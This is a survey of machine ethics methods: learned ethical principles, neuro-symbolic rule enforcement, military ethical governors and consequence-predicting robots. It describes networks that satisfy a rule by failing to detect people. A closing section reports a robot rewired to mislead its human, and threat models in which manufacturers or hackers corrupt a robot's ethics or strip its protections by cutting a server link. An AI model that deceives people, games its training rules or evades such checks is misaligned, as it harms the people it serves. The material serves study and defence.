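*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) drops the fixed list of duties and begins with none. An ethicist names the relevant features of each case while entering it. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects a contradiction. If both verdicts are correct, the ethicist must then add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale.

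One of GenEth's examples is a car that can take over from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not interfere. The two options differ only in how much they respect the driver's autonomy, so GenEth learns that an action is preferable if its autonomy score minus the alternative's is at least −1. In the second case, the driver is weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. The first rule gives the wrong answer here, so GenEth limits the autonomy condition to actions that are not much worse at staying in lane, and adds a second clause under which being better at staying in lane is enough. A third case, in which the driver is speeding to a hospital, already fits the revised principle, so GenEth leaves it unchanged. After six cases, the principle had five clauses.

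The Andersons later used GenEth to develop the duties and principle for a robot that looks after an elderly person. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) presents the robot in simulation and as a physical machine. It can charge its battery, remind the patient about medication, engage a patient who has not moved for some time, warn that it will call an overseer, call the overseer, or go back to waiting for a task. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how the robot chooses between these actions. A decision tree takes ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "refused medication", and scores all six actions on seven duties. A ten-clause principle then ranks the actions, and the robot carries out the top one.

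Suppose the robot's battery is full, it has reminded the patient, and the patient has refused the medication. Warning the patient and calling the overseer score the same on six duties, but warning violates autonomy by 1 and calling by 2, so warning ranks higher. Warning also ranks above going back to wait, because it does more to prevent harm. Liao and colleagues turn these comparisons into arguments that attack one another, and of the arguments for actions, only the one for warning survives. The robot can then cite the clause that defeated each alternative.

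Because the clauses are readable, readers can compare them with those of MedEthEx, which weighs autonomy against harm differently. In MedEthEx, a fully autonomous refusal outweighs any harm to the patient, while in the robot's principle, an advantage of 1 in preventing harm outweighs any loss of autonomy if the two actions are otherwise equal. None of the robot's ten perceptions records whether the patient understood what they were refusing, so it could not apply the MedEthEx threshold anyway.

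### How far ethicists agreed with GenEth

To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists a multiple-choice test and compared their answers with the program's. The 28 questions covered medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. A majority agreed with the program on every question, and all five agreed with it on 17.

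One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth on every question. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%, with individual rates from 75% to 89%. Also, 60% of the questions were cases from GenEth's training. A learned principle reproduces its training verdicts by construction, so those questions test only whether other ethicists share the trainers' opinions. Only the remaining 40%, which included two of the eight questions on assisted driving, can test whether the principle extends correctly to new cases.

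Most of the disagreement concerned refusals of treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx was built for. Anderson and Anderson expect better results if the questions point more clearly to the relevant ethical features. That would probably raise agreement, but it would also leave the ethicists less to judge, since noticing what matters in a case is part of judging it.

### Learning from the public and from data

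Edmond Awad, the Andersons and Beishui Liao proposed in 2020 to use the public's judgments instead of ethicists'. Researchers write short stories in which values conflict, ask people what should happen, and use machine learning to extract principles from the answers. The principles can summarise the policy the answers imply or guide a machine. Zhong and colleagues group this work with other systems that draw on surveys of the public. A survey avoids relying on a few experts. However, a rule that reproduces the most common answers also reproduces any prejudice behind them, and people may answer differently when a story is worded differently.

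In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) starts from data without scores for duties. Alcaraz wanted machines to follow norms that have exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions. For example, a ban on speeding might not apply to an ambulance unless the ambulance is empty. Writing these norms and exceptions by hand is too slow to be practical on a large scale, so an algorithm called ARIA extracts them from examples.

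ARIA treats each pairing of an attribute with a value as a possible argument. It divides the range of continuous attributes, such as speed, into intervals, six in Alcaraz's experiments. It then builds a general graph covering the whole dataset, in which arguments attack one another or the conclusion. One version also includes arguments that support others. For each case, ARIA builds a smaller graph from its facts, and the attacks in that graph explain the verdict. In the ambulance example, "ambulance" would attack the ban and "empty" would attack "ambulance", which restores the ban.

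Alcaraz tested several versions of ARIA on a range of datasets and compared their accuracy with that of a support vector machine, a standard classifier. A separate evaluation examined ARIA's explanations in two scenarios, each with a pair of outcomes to compare. Accuracy and explanation need separate tests because an attribute can predict a decision without being the reason for it. If past decision-makers mostly lifted the ban at night because most emergencies happened then, a graph that uses the hour to explain their decisions could be accurate and still give the wrong reason.

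### Can anyone codify ethics?

Some philosophers think that no method of this kind can capture moral judgement. John McDowell argued in 1979 that a mature moral outlook can't be codified. He thought that however carefully people write down their principles, they will meet cases where applying those principles mechanically seems wrong to them. On this view, a good person sees what matters in a situation, and no list of rules can replace that ability.

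According to Jonathan Dancy's particularism, a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. For example, giving somebody pleasure usually counts in favour of an action, but a torturer's pleasure makes torture worse. Particularists therefore judge case by case and, according to Zhong and colleagues, treat ethical theories as rules of thumb.

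The Andersons' clauses rule out Dancy's possibility because they set only minimum scores, so raising an action's score on a duty can never make it fail a clause it already met. If somebody scores the torturer's pleasure as a benefit, it can only help the case for torture. An ethicist can prevent this by scoring the pleasure as zero or as a harm, but then the ethicist has made the particularist's judgement before the program starts, and the learned rule does not contain it.

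Ross's theory offers a partial reply. Any duty can give way to another, so a single exception does not refute it. "Keep your promises" remains a duty even when breaking a promise would save a life. But Ross still assumed that each duty always counts in the same direction, which Dancy denies. Ross also left the weighing of duties to human judgement in each case. The Andersons replace that judgement with fixed clauses, which the program applies mechanically until somebody retrains it, so McDowell's objection applies to the clauses even if it does not apply to Ross.

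### Cases that nobody foresaw

Miles Brundage argued in a 2014 review of machine ethics that programmed principles may be useful in narrow domains but cannot guarantee good behaviour from a system that works across many, because neither the rules nor the training examples will cover every situation it meets.

The Andersons largely accept the restriction. They think that each field, such as medicine, law or journalism, has its own set of duties, and that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. In a domain with 18 possible cases, people can check every verdict, but somebody still has to notice when a situation falls outside the domain. For example, if the patient who refuses the antibiotic has a contagious infection, MedEthEx's advice is still to accept the refusal, because it scores only harm to the patient and not the danger to everybody else. Leaving disputed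 cases to people does not always work either. Hooker and Kim point out that a machine may face a situation in which it has to act, and that not choosing is itself a choice.

The other reply is to revise the rule whenever a new case exposes a mistake, much as Baum and colleagues let a supervisor correct their robot. GenEth's driving principle shows how this would work. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would bring the car back into the lane and hit the person. Under one learned clause, an action is preferable if it is at least 1 point better at staying in lane, and taking control is 2 points better. Under another, an action is preferable if it is at least 1 point better at preventing harm to people, and leaving the driver alone is 4 points better. Each action is therefore preferable to the other, so the principle doesn't determine which to take.

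If an ethicist enters this case, GenEth has to tighten the lane clause, for instance by adding that the action must not be much worse at preventing harm. But somebody has to think of the case first, or learn of it from an accident. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system might do, and the method provides no way to tell how many more would be enough. Tightening a clause can also change the verdict in other cases that nobody has checked.

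### Whose judgements train the system

The Andersons rely on ethicists for the verdict that each revision needs, arguing that long and careful thought about ethics produces expertise. Hooker and Kim reply that moral intuitions vary with irrelevant features of a situation and that professionals' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. Their evidence for the second point is indirect, as they admit, because the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not test their intuitions.

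Hooker and Kim also criticise the scoring of autonomy. In their example, a company gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, because this will satisfy the media and benefit 10,000 shareholders. They argue that the violation of the manager's autonomy would have to score −10,001 to outweigh the benefits, but only −2 if there were one shareholder. The Andersons' programs avoid this problem because they don't add up scores. Under clause 1 of MedEthEx, a large enough difference in autonomy outweighs any benefit. But the example does expose a gap, because the scores combine the size of a benefit with the number of people who receive it and don't record who those people are. A rule learned from cases about one patient doesn't cover sacrificing that patient for others.

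Readable principles at least help people find the source of a disagreement. Although GenEth cannot show which of two ethicists is right, Anderson and Anderson note that it shows whether they disagree because they noticed different features, judged them present to different degrees or weighed them differently.

Hooker and Kim prefer not to rely on intuitions. They apply a version of the Kantian test that Olson formalised to the reasons for an action. For example, an ambulance driver who is late for a meeting with the boss turns on the siren to get through heavy traffic. If all drivers did this whenever it was important to be on time, the city would stop it, so the action fails the test. But if the driver's reasons apply only to meetings with the boss in heavy traffic, the action passes, because such occasions are rare. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that is still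 true of the driver's reasoning, and somebody has to judge which description that is.

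## Connecting rules to what a neural network perceives

People supplied the facts for most of the programs described so far. Modellers typed in the trolley scene, and health workers scored their patients' refusals. A robot among strangers has to get its facts from sensors, usually through a neural network. The network learns from examples to turn an image into labels such as "person". A rule that protects people then applies only to those the network labels "person".

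Suppose the bridge robot has a camera and a neural network that misses 2% of the people standing in its way. The robot obeys its rule and never steps onto a square labeled B. If someone blocks the bridge on one crossing in ten, the robot meets about 100 people in 1,000 crossings. A robot that crosses whenever it detects nobody will push an average of mn people into the water, where m is the miss rate and n is the number of people it meets. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one push is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. With m = 0.02 and n = 100, the robot pushes two people on average, and the chance of at least one push is about 87%. The robot's log would contain no violations, because the log relies on the same labels as the rule.

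The average miss rate can also be much lower than the rate in dangerous conditions. If one meeting in ten happens at dusk, an average of 2% could mean 1% in daylight and 11% at dusk. A second camera would cut the average to 0.04% if its errors were independent of the first camera's, but both may miss a person in a dark coat. Engineers can make the network more sensitive, but this causes more false alarms, which can also do harm. In the rule set of Baum and colleagues, rescuing outranks waiting, so a robot that mistakes a floating log for a drowning person might push a real person off the bridge to reach the log.

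Detectors also get worse when they are used in a new place. In *ROAD-Waymo* (2024), a detector trained on driving videos from Oxford scored 24.1 out of 100 for detecting agents such as pedestrians and cars in Oxford, but 5.3 on footage from US cities. A detector trained on the US footage scored 15.4 on it, so harder scenes explain only part of the drop.

### Penalties for breaking a rule

Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with logical rules. In *ROAD-R* (2022), Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues wrote 243 rules for the 41 labels in a set of driving videos. Most state that two labels exclude each other. For example, a traffic light can't be red and green at once. The team kept only rules that every labelled object satisfied, and left out norms such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings", which people sometimes break. The rules therefore describe what can happen rather than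 what ought to, but engineers can use the same techniques to enforce norms.

Six detectors trained without the rules broke at least one of them in more than 90% of their predictions. Some of these violations may be omissions, since a prediction with no labels breaks two rules. More accurate detectors did not reliably produce fewer violations.

One way to teach a network a rule is to change its loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Take the norm B → W: if a person is on the next bridge square, the robot waits. The network outputs a probability for each symbol, p(B) and p(W). The semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds, treating the symbols as independent. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give the general formula:

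L = −ln Σ Π p(c)^ν(c) · (1 − p(c))^(1 − ν(c))

The sum covers every assignment ν of true (1) or false (0) that satisfies the rule, and the product covers every symbol c. Of the four assignments, only the one with a person on the square and no waiting breaks B → W, so the loss is −ln(1 − p(B)(1 − p(W))).

If p(B) is 0.9 and p(W) is 0.3, the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37, and the loss is 0.99. Raising p(W) to 0.8 reduces the loss to 0.20, which is what the designers want. But leaving p(W) at 0.3 and lowering p(B) to 0.2 reduces it further, to 0.15, so the network can satisfy the rule by failing to detect the person. Labelled images of people on the bridge would counteract this. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) warns that the problem is worst when the rules provide most of the training signal, because a network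 can then satisfy "if P then Q" by never outputting P.

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. In the usual version, "and" becomes multiplication and "not A" becomes 1 − A. If "B → W" is written as "not both B and not W", its truth value is again 0.37, and the loss is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. However, the value can change when a formula repeats a statement. "B and B" means the same as B, but its value is 0.81 instead of 0.9. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that logically equivalent rules can therefore produce different losses, a problem that semantic loss avoids.

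Neither method guarantees that the finished system will follow the rule. Semantic loss uses the rule only during training, so even a network that reached zero loss may break it on a new image. Logic Tensor Networks also use the rule after training to select an output, but that output can still be inconsistent with the rule.

### Outputs that cannot break a rule

The rule has to stay in the running system to guarantee that decisions follow it. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, calculates the probability of a decision by adding up the probabilities of all the descriptions of the scene that are consistent with that decision. A decision that contradicts the rules gets a probability of zero.

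Other systems build the rules into the network's last layer. *MultiplexNet* (2021) did this and achieved 100% compliance with rules that include arithmetic. In *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025), Stoian and Giunchiglia present the Disjunctive Refinement Layer, which handles linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". They built it for networks that generate artificial tables of data. Without the layer, these networks often broke the rules, in extreme cases in every row.

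*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) explains how the layer works. Before training, a program puts the network's outputs in a fixed order and derives constraints on each output that ensure the later outputs can still satisfy the rules. When the network runs, the layer processes the outputs in that order, keeping any value within the permitted range and changing any other value to the nearest permitted one.

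The order can matter a great deal. Suppose a rule requires the robot to stay at least 2 metres from a person or have a speed of 0, and the network outputs a distance of 1.5 metres and a speed of 0.8 metres per second. If distance comes first, it stays at 1.5 and the layer reduces the speed to 0. If speed comes first, it stays at 0.8 and the layer changes the distance estimate to 2. Both results satisfy the rule, but in the second case the robot keeps moving near a person who is still 1.5 metres away. Designers can prevent this by letting the layer correct only actions, as shields do.

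| Method | Rule during training | Rule in the running system | Guaranteed to satisfy the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | Adds a penalty | Not used | No |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Adds a penalty | Helps select the output | No |
| DeepProbLog | Determines each decision's probability | Determines each decision's probability | Yes |
| Constraint layer | Can correct the output | Corrects the output | Yes |

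Guaranteeing that a network follows the rules need not reduce its accuracy. The best model from Giunchiglia and colleagues combined a penalty for breaking rules during training with a correction of its output. It never broke a rule, and its precision score rose from 30.78 to 31.81. The gain is small because labels that follow the rules can still be wrong. The 243 rules exclude nearly all of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels, but they allow 4,985,868, only one of which is correct for a given object.

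### Correct decisions from the wrong symbols

The guarantees in the table cover only the relation between a system's symbols and its decisions. Marconato and colleagues show what can go wrong with a car that must stop if, and only if, there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network turns each dashcam image into probabilities for the symbols "pedestrian" and "red light", and a logical layer uses them to derive "stop" or "go". The training images are usually labelled only with the correct decision, because labelling every pedestrian and light is expensive.

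If a rule treats pedestrians and red lights the same way, a network that outputs "red light" for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights still makes the correct decision on every image. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the decisions are accurate and comply with the rule but the symbols have the wrong meanings. Training can't correct the swap because it doesn't increase the training loss, even if the training set includes every combination of pedestrians and lights.

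The number of possible shortcuts grows quickly. With two symbols there are four kinds of scene, and three of them require the car to stop. The network can give each of these three scenes any of the three descriptions without changing the decision, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign descriptions, and only one is correct. In general, M descriptions that lead to the same decision multiply the number of assignments by M^M.

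The swap does no harm on the road as long as the car uses only this rule, though when the car stops for a person, its explanation will be that the light was red. Reusing the network elsewhere can be dangerous. Marconato and colleagues imagine installing it in an autonomous ambulance, whose rules allow it to cross red lights in an emergency. In an emergency, the ambulance would drive on when there are pedestrians in the road, even though its rule is correct and the network made no wrong decisions in the car.

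Shortcuts also occur in practice. Andolfi and Giunchiglia trained four systems on pairs of handwritten digits, giving them only the sum of each pair and a restricted set of combinations. When tested on individual digits, semantic loss and DeepProbLog each got 8% right, Logic Tensor Networks 13%, and CCN+, a constraint layer, 3%. Random guessing would get about 10%. DeepProbLog and CCN+ both guarantee that their outputs satisfy the rules, but they still misidentified most of the digits.

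### Finding and repairing shortcuts

Designers can look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules and tests whether a set of rules allows exactly one meaning for each symbol. The test uses answer set programming, as the trolley program of Berreby and colleagues did. The car's rule fails such a test because swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves it unchanged.

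One remedy is to add a rule that distinguishes the two symbols. If the designers add that a light can't be red and green at once, the network can no longer output "red light" for a pedestrian who appears next to a green light. This works only if the training data include such scenes. Another remedy is to train the network on a second task that uses the same symbols. Driving an ambulance in an emergency would separate them, because the ambulance should go at a red light but stop for a pedestrian. But somebody has to realise that the difference matters and collect the examples.

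The most direct remedy is to label the symbols themselves. This is expensive, and in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of symbols. Andolfi and Giunchiglia use prototypes to reduce the number of labels needed. Their network turns each image into a point in an abstract space, and a concept's prototype is the average of its labelled examples. Each new image gets the concept with the nearest prototype. With one labelled image per digit, the four systems recognised between 95% and 98% of the digits.

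Real driving images were much harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 of them for 21 concepts, and DeepProbLog's score for recognising the concepts rose from 0.08 to 0.16 out of 1. The spread between runs, 0.13 to 0.15, was well above that gain. In the August 2026 revision of their overview, Marconato and colleagues list four remedies that researchers have tried on this driving task, including direct labels and prototypes, but none removed all the shortcuts.

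If shortcuts remain, a system can at least indicate which symbols are unreliable. A method called *bears* trains several networks that all make correct decisions but differ as much as possible in what their symbols mean. The networks give similar outputs for symbols whose meaning the task determines and different outputs for the rest, so their average is uncertain about the unreliable symbols. Ordinary neuro-symbolic systems tend to assign high confidence even to symbols with the wrong meaning.

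Designers still have to decide what a machine should do when it is uncertain. *NAEL* (Lerma and Peñaloza, 2025) proposes a design in which a layer of deontic logic reasons about the output of neural networks, and each belief carries a measure of uncertainty. In its illustrative example, a machine divides scarce water between two communities and a wildlife sanctuary. If the data about one community are very uncertain, the machine may give that community a lower priority. People there could then receive less water because sensors cover their community poorly.

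### Rules and examples in one algebra

Algebraic machine learning, introduced in *Algebraic Machine Learning* (2018), uses no neural network and expresses rules and training examples in the same form. Its basic symbols, called constants, can stand for things like "red light", "moving" and "unsafe", and a scene is a combination of them. A rule can state that the scene "red light, moving" contains "unsafe", and a training example can state that "green light, moving" does not.

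The program learns by creating and removing atoms. Each atom is linked to some of the constants and is present in a scene if at least one of those constants is. A scene contains "unsafe" if every atom linked to "unsafe" is present in it. An atom linked to "unsafe" and "fog" would break the rule about red lights, because it is absent when a car moves through a red light in clear weather, so the program removes it. An atom linked to "unsafe" and "red light" fits the rule, and it also fits the example because it is absent from the scene with the green light.

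*Representing Human Ethical Requirements in Hybrid Machine Learning Models* (Fox and Rey, 2024) uses this method to represent ethical requirements in two models. The first uses data about locations, traffic events and weather to classify driving as safe (following traffic regulations) or unsafe (violating them). The second uses ten features of the way people walk to help diagnose functional disorders, which are bodily impairments that medicine can't fully explain. The paper describes how to set up both models, which shows that the method can represent such requirements, but it doesn't show how well the method works because it reports no accuracy or violation rates.

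The second case contains no ethical rule. The only knowledge that people add to the examples is that each feature is a number with an order. People built the model to improve access to healthcare, but the algebra does not include that ethical purpose.

Méndez, Martin-Maroto and de Polavieja (2026) later tested the method on ordinary classification in *Algebraic Machine Learning for Small-to-Medium Datasets Is Competitive against Strong Standard Baselines*. It outperformed standard methods overall on 12 image datasets, with 50 to 2,000 training examples. On 29 tabular datasets, XGBoost, a standard method, did best.

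These results also show a difficulty for written rules. If the algebra enforces the rule about red lights, the rule holds in every new scene that contains "red light" and "moving". But the relations learned from examples usually don't hold exactly for new cases, so the program must choose a label by finding the one with the fewest missing atoms or, for better results, by training a statistical model that gives each atom a weight. Choosing a label this way doesn't guarantee that it will agree with a written rule. The program also needs a source for the constant "red light", and if that source is a detector, it will introduce its own errors.

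Fox and Rey emphasise limits that apply to every kind of machine learning. Requirements change, sometimes overnight, as when a town lowers a speed limit. A program could collect new speed limits automatically, but people would have to enter changes to the employment rules for delivery drivers, who may speed because their pay falls if they are late. People can also disagree about the result even when the program follows its rules. Everyone has agreed in advance on what a red light means, but patients who are convinced that they have a functional disorder may consider it unethical if a model's analysis leads a clinic to deny them treatment.

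## Robots that predict and score consequences before acting

After correctly recognising a person, a robot must still predict how its next move would affect them. In the trolley programs, a modeller wrote down the consequences of each action beforehand. Some robots predict the consequences themselves just before they move, and a governor then compares those predictions with written principles.

### A governor for armed robots

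Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an early governor of this kind for military robots. It sits between an armed robot's control program and the hardware that carries out the program's commands. They named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits.

The governor examines only lethal actions. When the control program proposes an attack, the governor receives the proposal, the robot's sensor data and any outside intelligence about the target. It also retrieves constraints from memory. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which can be changed only with special permission under a two-key system. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Each constraint has a plain-language description, a logical condition, a label that marks it as a prohibition or an obligation, and a switch that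 turns it on or off. For example, one prohibition applies if the robot has identified its target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

The governor turns the incoming data into statements such as "target within kill zone" and then makes three checks in a fixed order:

1. No active prohibition may apply to the attack.
2. At least one active obligation must require it. The governor therefore also blocks an attack that nothing forbids but nothing requires.
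3. There must be a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm to bystanders and buildings within a limit.

The limit on collateral damage depends on the military necessity of the target, rated from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 allows no collateral damage, 2 allows a low level, 3 and 4 allow a medium level, and 5 allows a high level. The governor starts with the most effective weapon. It tries every release point that would destroy the target, discards those that would violate a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least estimated collateral damage. If that damage exceeds the limit, the governor tries the next weapon, and if no weapon is left, it blocks the attack.

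After blocking an attack, the robot resumes its mission, and the governor reports which constraint was responsible. The governor can therefore veto an attack or change how the robot carries it out, but it can't make the robot protect anyone.

Arkin's team demonstrated the prototype in simulation, with an unmanned aircraft whose control program proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where the mission allowed attacks. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi.

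The governor stops at the first weapon whose damage is acceptable, so once it had accepted the bomb it did not evaluate the aircraft's missiles. In the simulation's hypothetical figures, the bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet, while a missile has a 20% chance and endangers civilians only within 20 feet. By placing the bomb before the missiles in the search, the designers gave destroying the target priority over sparing the taxi. That priority is set in the search procedure and does not appear in the list of constraints.

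The demonstrations show that the checks work on the facts supplied to them, but not how often a real aircraft would get those facts right. The governor requires a minimum level of certainty about each target, but Arkin's team assumed that sensors would eventually be able to tell soldiers from civilians in battle. When asked whether the US Defense Department would use the design, Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in a project and get little or no feedback. He also told Robohub that the group had developed an "intervening" version of the governor for health care.

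### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that can also detect when somebody else needs help. Its consequence engine is a simulator that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. The robot could move around without it, but could not ask what would happen if it took a particular action. The engine repeats four steps:

1. List the robot's possible next actions.
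2. Simulate each one, including the movements of everyone nearby.
3. Score the resulting danger to each party, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. Apply the safety logic and pass the result to the controller.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four options:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
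|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

Under the safety logic, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that leaves the human in the least danger. Here the possible actions have different safety scores for the human, so the robot turns right and bumps into the human. If the human weren't there, it would turn left or stand still.

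The robot's own danger counts only when the human's danger scores are equal. If one action scored 0 for the robot and 4 for the human, and another scored 10 for the robot and 3 for the human, the robot would choose the second, destroying itself to reduce the human's danger by one point.

Winfield and colleagues point out that this closely matches Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. These two requirements conflict when only a collision can prevent a worse harm, and the robot uses the scores of 4 and 10 to choose between them. Strict double effect would instead forbid the collision, as it forbade Bob's amputation, because a harm is the means to the rescue. Winfield and colleagues call their robot "minimally ethical" and do not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical.

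### One "human" in danger, then two

The experimenters tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Robot A had the engine, and robot H stood in for the human. H could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, which was a virtual square 60 cm wide in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. A tracking system supplied each robot's position, and the experimenters gave A the hole's location, so the tests did not depend on A's ability to recognise people or hazards.

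A laptop ran the simulations and refreshed them every half second. In that time it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement, enough for 10 seconds of each of 30 actions. Each action was a drive to a point on a grid. A point scored better the closer it was to A's goal, and the engine penalised points that would take A into the hole. If the simulation showed H in danger, a stronger term favoured points close to H.

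There were three trials:

- **A alone.** The direct route to A's goal led through the hole. A drove around it every time.
- **A and one H.** H headed straight for the hole. A left its route and drove towards H, whose obstacle avoidance then turned it away from the hole. A rescued H every time and went on to its goal.
- **A and two Hs.** Both headed for the hole from the same distance. Out of 33 runs, A saved one of them in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14.

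Winfield and colleagues do not say how many runs produced the perfect records in the first two trials. The exact counts for the third trial come from Winfield's (2014) blog post of the same title as the paper, which also explains the failures. A saved nobody in 42% of the runs, although it had time to save one. The videos showed what Winfield calls dithering, in which A started towards one H, turned almost immediately towards the other, and lost the time it needed to reach either.

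This happened because the engine started afresh every half second and kept no record of the rescue already under way. When both Hs were in about equal danger, a tiny change in position could reverse the ranking. The successes depended on luck, because the robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment. As a result, the engine sometimes detected danger to one H first, and A went to its rescue. In the three double rescues, A saved the first H so quickly that it could still reach the second.

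A could follow its rule by choosing the best action according to each new simulation and still save neither H, because the rule applies to one choice at a time and a rescue takes a series of choices. Someone checking each choice separately would therefore find full compliance even in a run where both Hs fell into the hole.

Winfield and colleagues considered adding a rule for choosing between the two Hs but left it out because they thought ethicists should write it. However, a robot could finish a rescue without judging whose life matters more, by picking one H at random and keeping to that choice. A reader of Winfield's blog quoted a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* in which robots do this when two harms are equal. The robot should still give up a rescue once the person has turned away from danger without help.

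### Asimov's laws in order

Asimov's Second Law tells a robot to obey humans unless this conflicts with the First Law, and the Third tells it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, implemented all three on a NAO, a humanoid robot about 60 cm tall. They put the laws in a separate "ethical layer" so that people could inspect it and prove things about it independently of the rest of the robot.

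A second NAO played the human. The arena had two destinations, one of which the experimenters designated as dangerous. About once a second, the robot inferred from the human's gaze where the human was going. It then considered up to five places to go itself: the two destinations and three points on the human's predicted path. For each, it predicted where both of them would end up and calculated their safety from their distance d to the danger, in metres:

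safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Someone who reaches the dangerous spot scores about 0.08, and someone who stops half a metre away scores about 0.92. If the human's predicted safety is 0.75 or less, meaning the human would end up within about 36 cm of the danger, the action's value is the human's safety. Otherwise, its value combines the robot's own safety with a term that rewards obeying an order and penalises disobeying it. Obedience changes the total by more than the robot's own safety can, so the Second Law outranks the Third. The robot switches to the best action only if its value exceeds the next best action's by at least 0.2. This margin prevents switching over small differences, but it wouldn't help a robot choose between two equally urgent rescues.

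Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments with the same code, and their plots show five trials of each:

- The robot's original destination was dangerous, and nobody gave it an order. It went to the safe one.
- The human ordered it to the dangerous destination. It went there.
- The human walked towards danger. The robot intercepted the human, although this took it closer to the danger than the human got.
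- The human walked towards danger after ordering the robot to the other destination. The robot intercepted the human first and then carried out the order.

The robot's behaviour followed the order of the laws throughout. But its model assumed that the human would walk in a straight line and stop within half a metre of the robot, and the experimenters had programmed the second NAO, which played the human, to do just that. The second NAO was also slower, at about 3 cm per second against the robot's 8. The experiments therefore tested whether the robot acts correctly when its predictions are good. A real person might step around the robot and keep walking. Vanderelst and Winfield say that a good enough model of the human may be the hardest part of the layer to build, though they expect it to be feasible for robots with a narrow job.

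### Reversing the scores

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) showed that a small change can make a robot that predicts and scores consequences act against the person it is meant to protect. The two NAOs played a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, one right and one wrong, and only the robot had the answer. It could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button, and it predicted that the human would go wherever it pointed.

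For each action, the robot predicted where it and the human would end up. It then scored each of them with the same formula as before, with d now the distance from the wrong button. One line of code combined the two scores into the value of the action:

- **Ethical:** the value is the human's score. When the human headed for the wrong button, the robot waved its arms and pointed to the right one. Otherwise it did nothing.
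- **Competitive:** the value is the robot's own score. The robot walked to the right button itself and ignored what the human wanted, sometimes blocking the way.
- **Aggressive:** the value is the human's score with a minus sign. When the human headed for the right button, the robot pointed to the wrong one. When the human was already making a mistake, it did nothing.

Suppose the human is walking to the wrong button. Doing nothing gives the human a score of about 0.08, and pointing to the right button gives a score close to 1, so the ethical robot points. With the minus sign, these scores become −0.08 and nearly −1, so doing nothing scores higher. Both robots make the same predictions. The aggressive robot gains nothing from the human's loss, and it is effective because it predicts the human's behavior well.

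Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", since helping and harming someone require the same knowledge. They draw a strong conclusion from it, however. The danger that somebody will corrupt a robot's ethics is so great, they argue, that it raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. They describe three ways this could happen, each with a partial defence:

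| Who changes the ethics | Defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A dishonest manufacturer | Ethical standards and fear of a scandal | No technical measure prevents it |
| A user or support engineer, by mistake or on purpose | Fixed settings that neither can reach | Hackers may still get in |
| A hacker, possibly across a whole fleet of cars | Encryption, or checking the rules against a secure server | Hackers may steal the keys |

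Some of these defences have drawbacks. Fixed settings prevent the local corrections that make readable principles attractive. If the server check fails, Vanderelst and Winfield would have the robot keep operating without its explicit ethics. An attacker could then turn off the protection just by cutting the connection. Stopping the robot instead would be safer in a living room, but not in the fast lane of a motorway.

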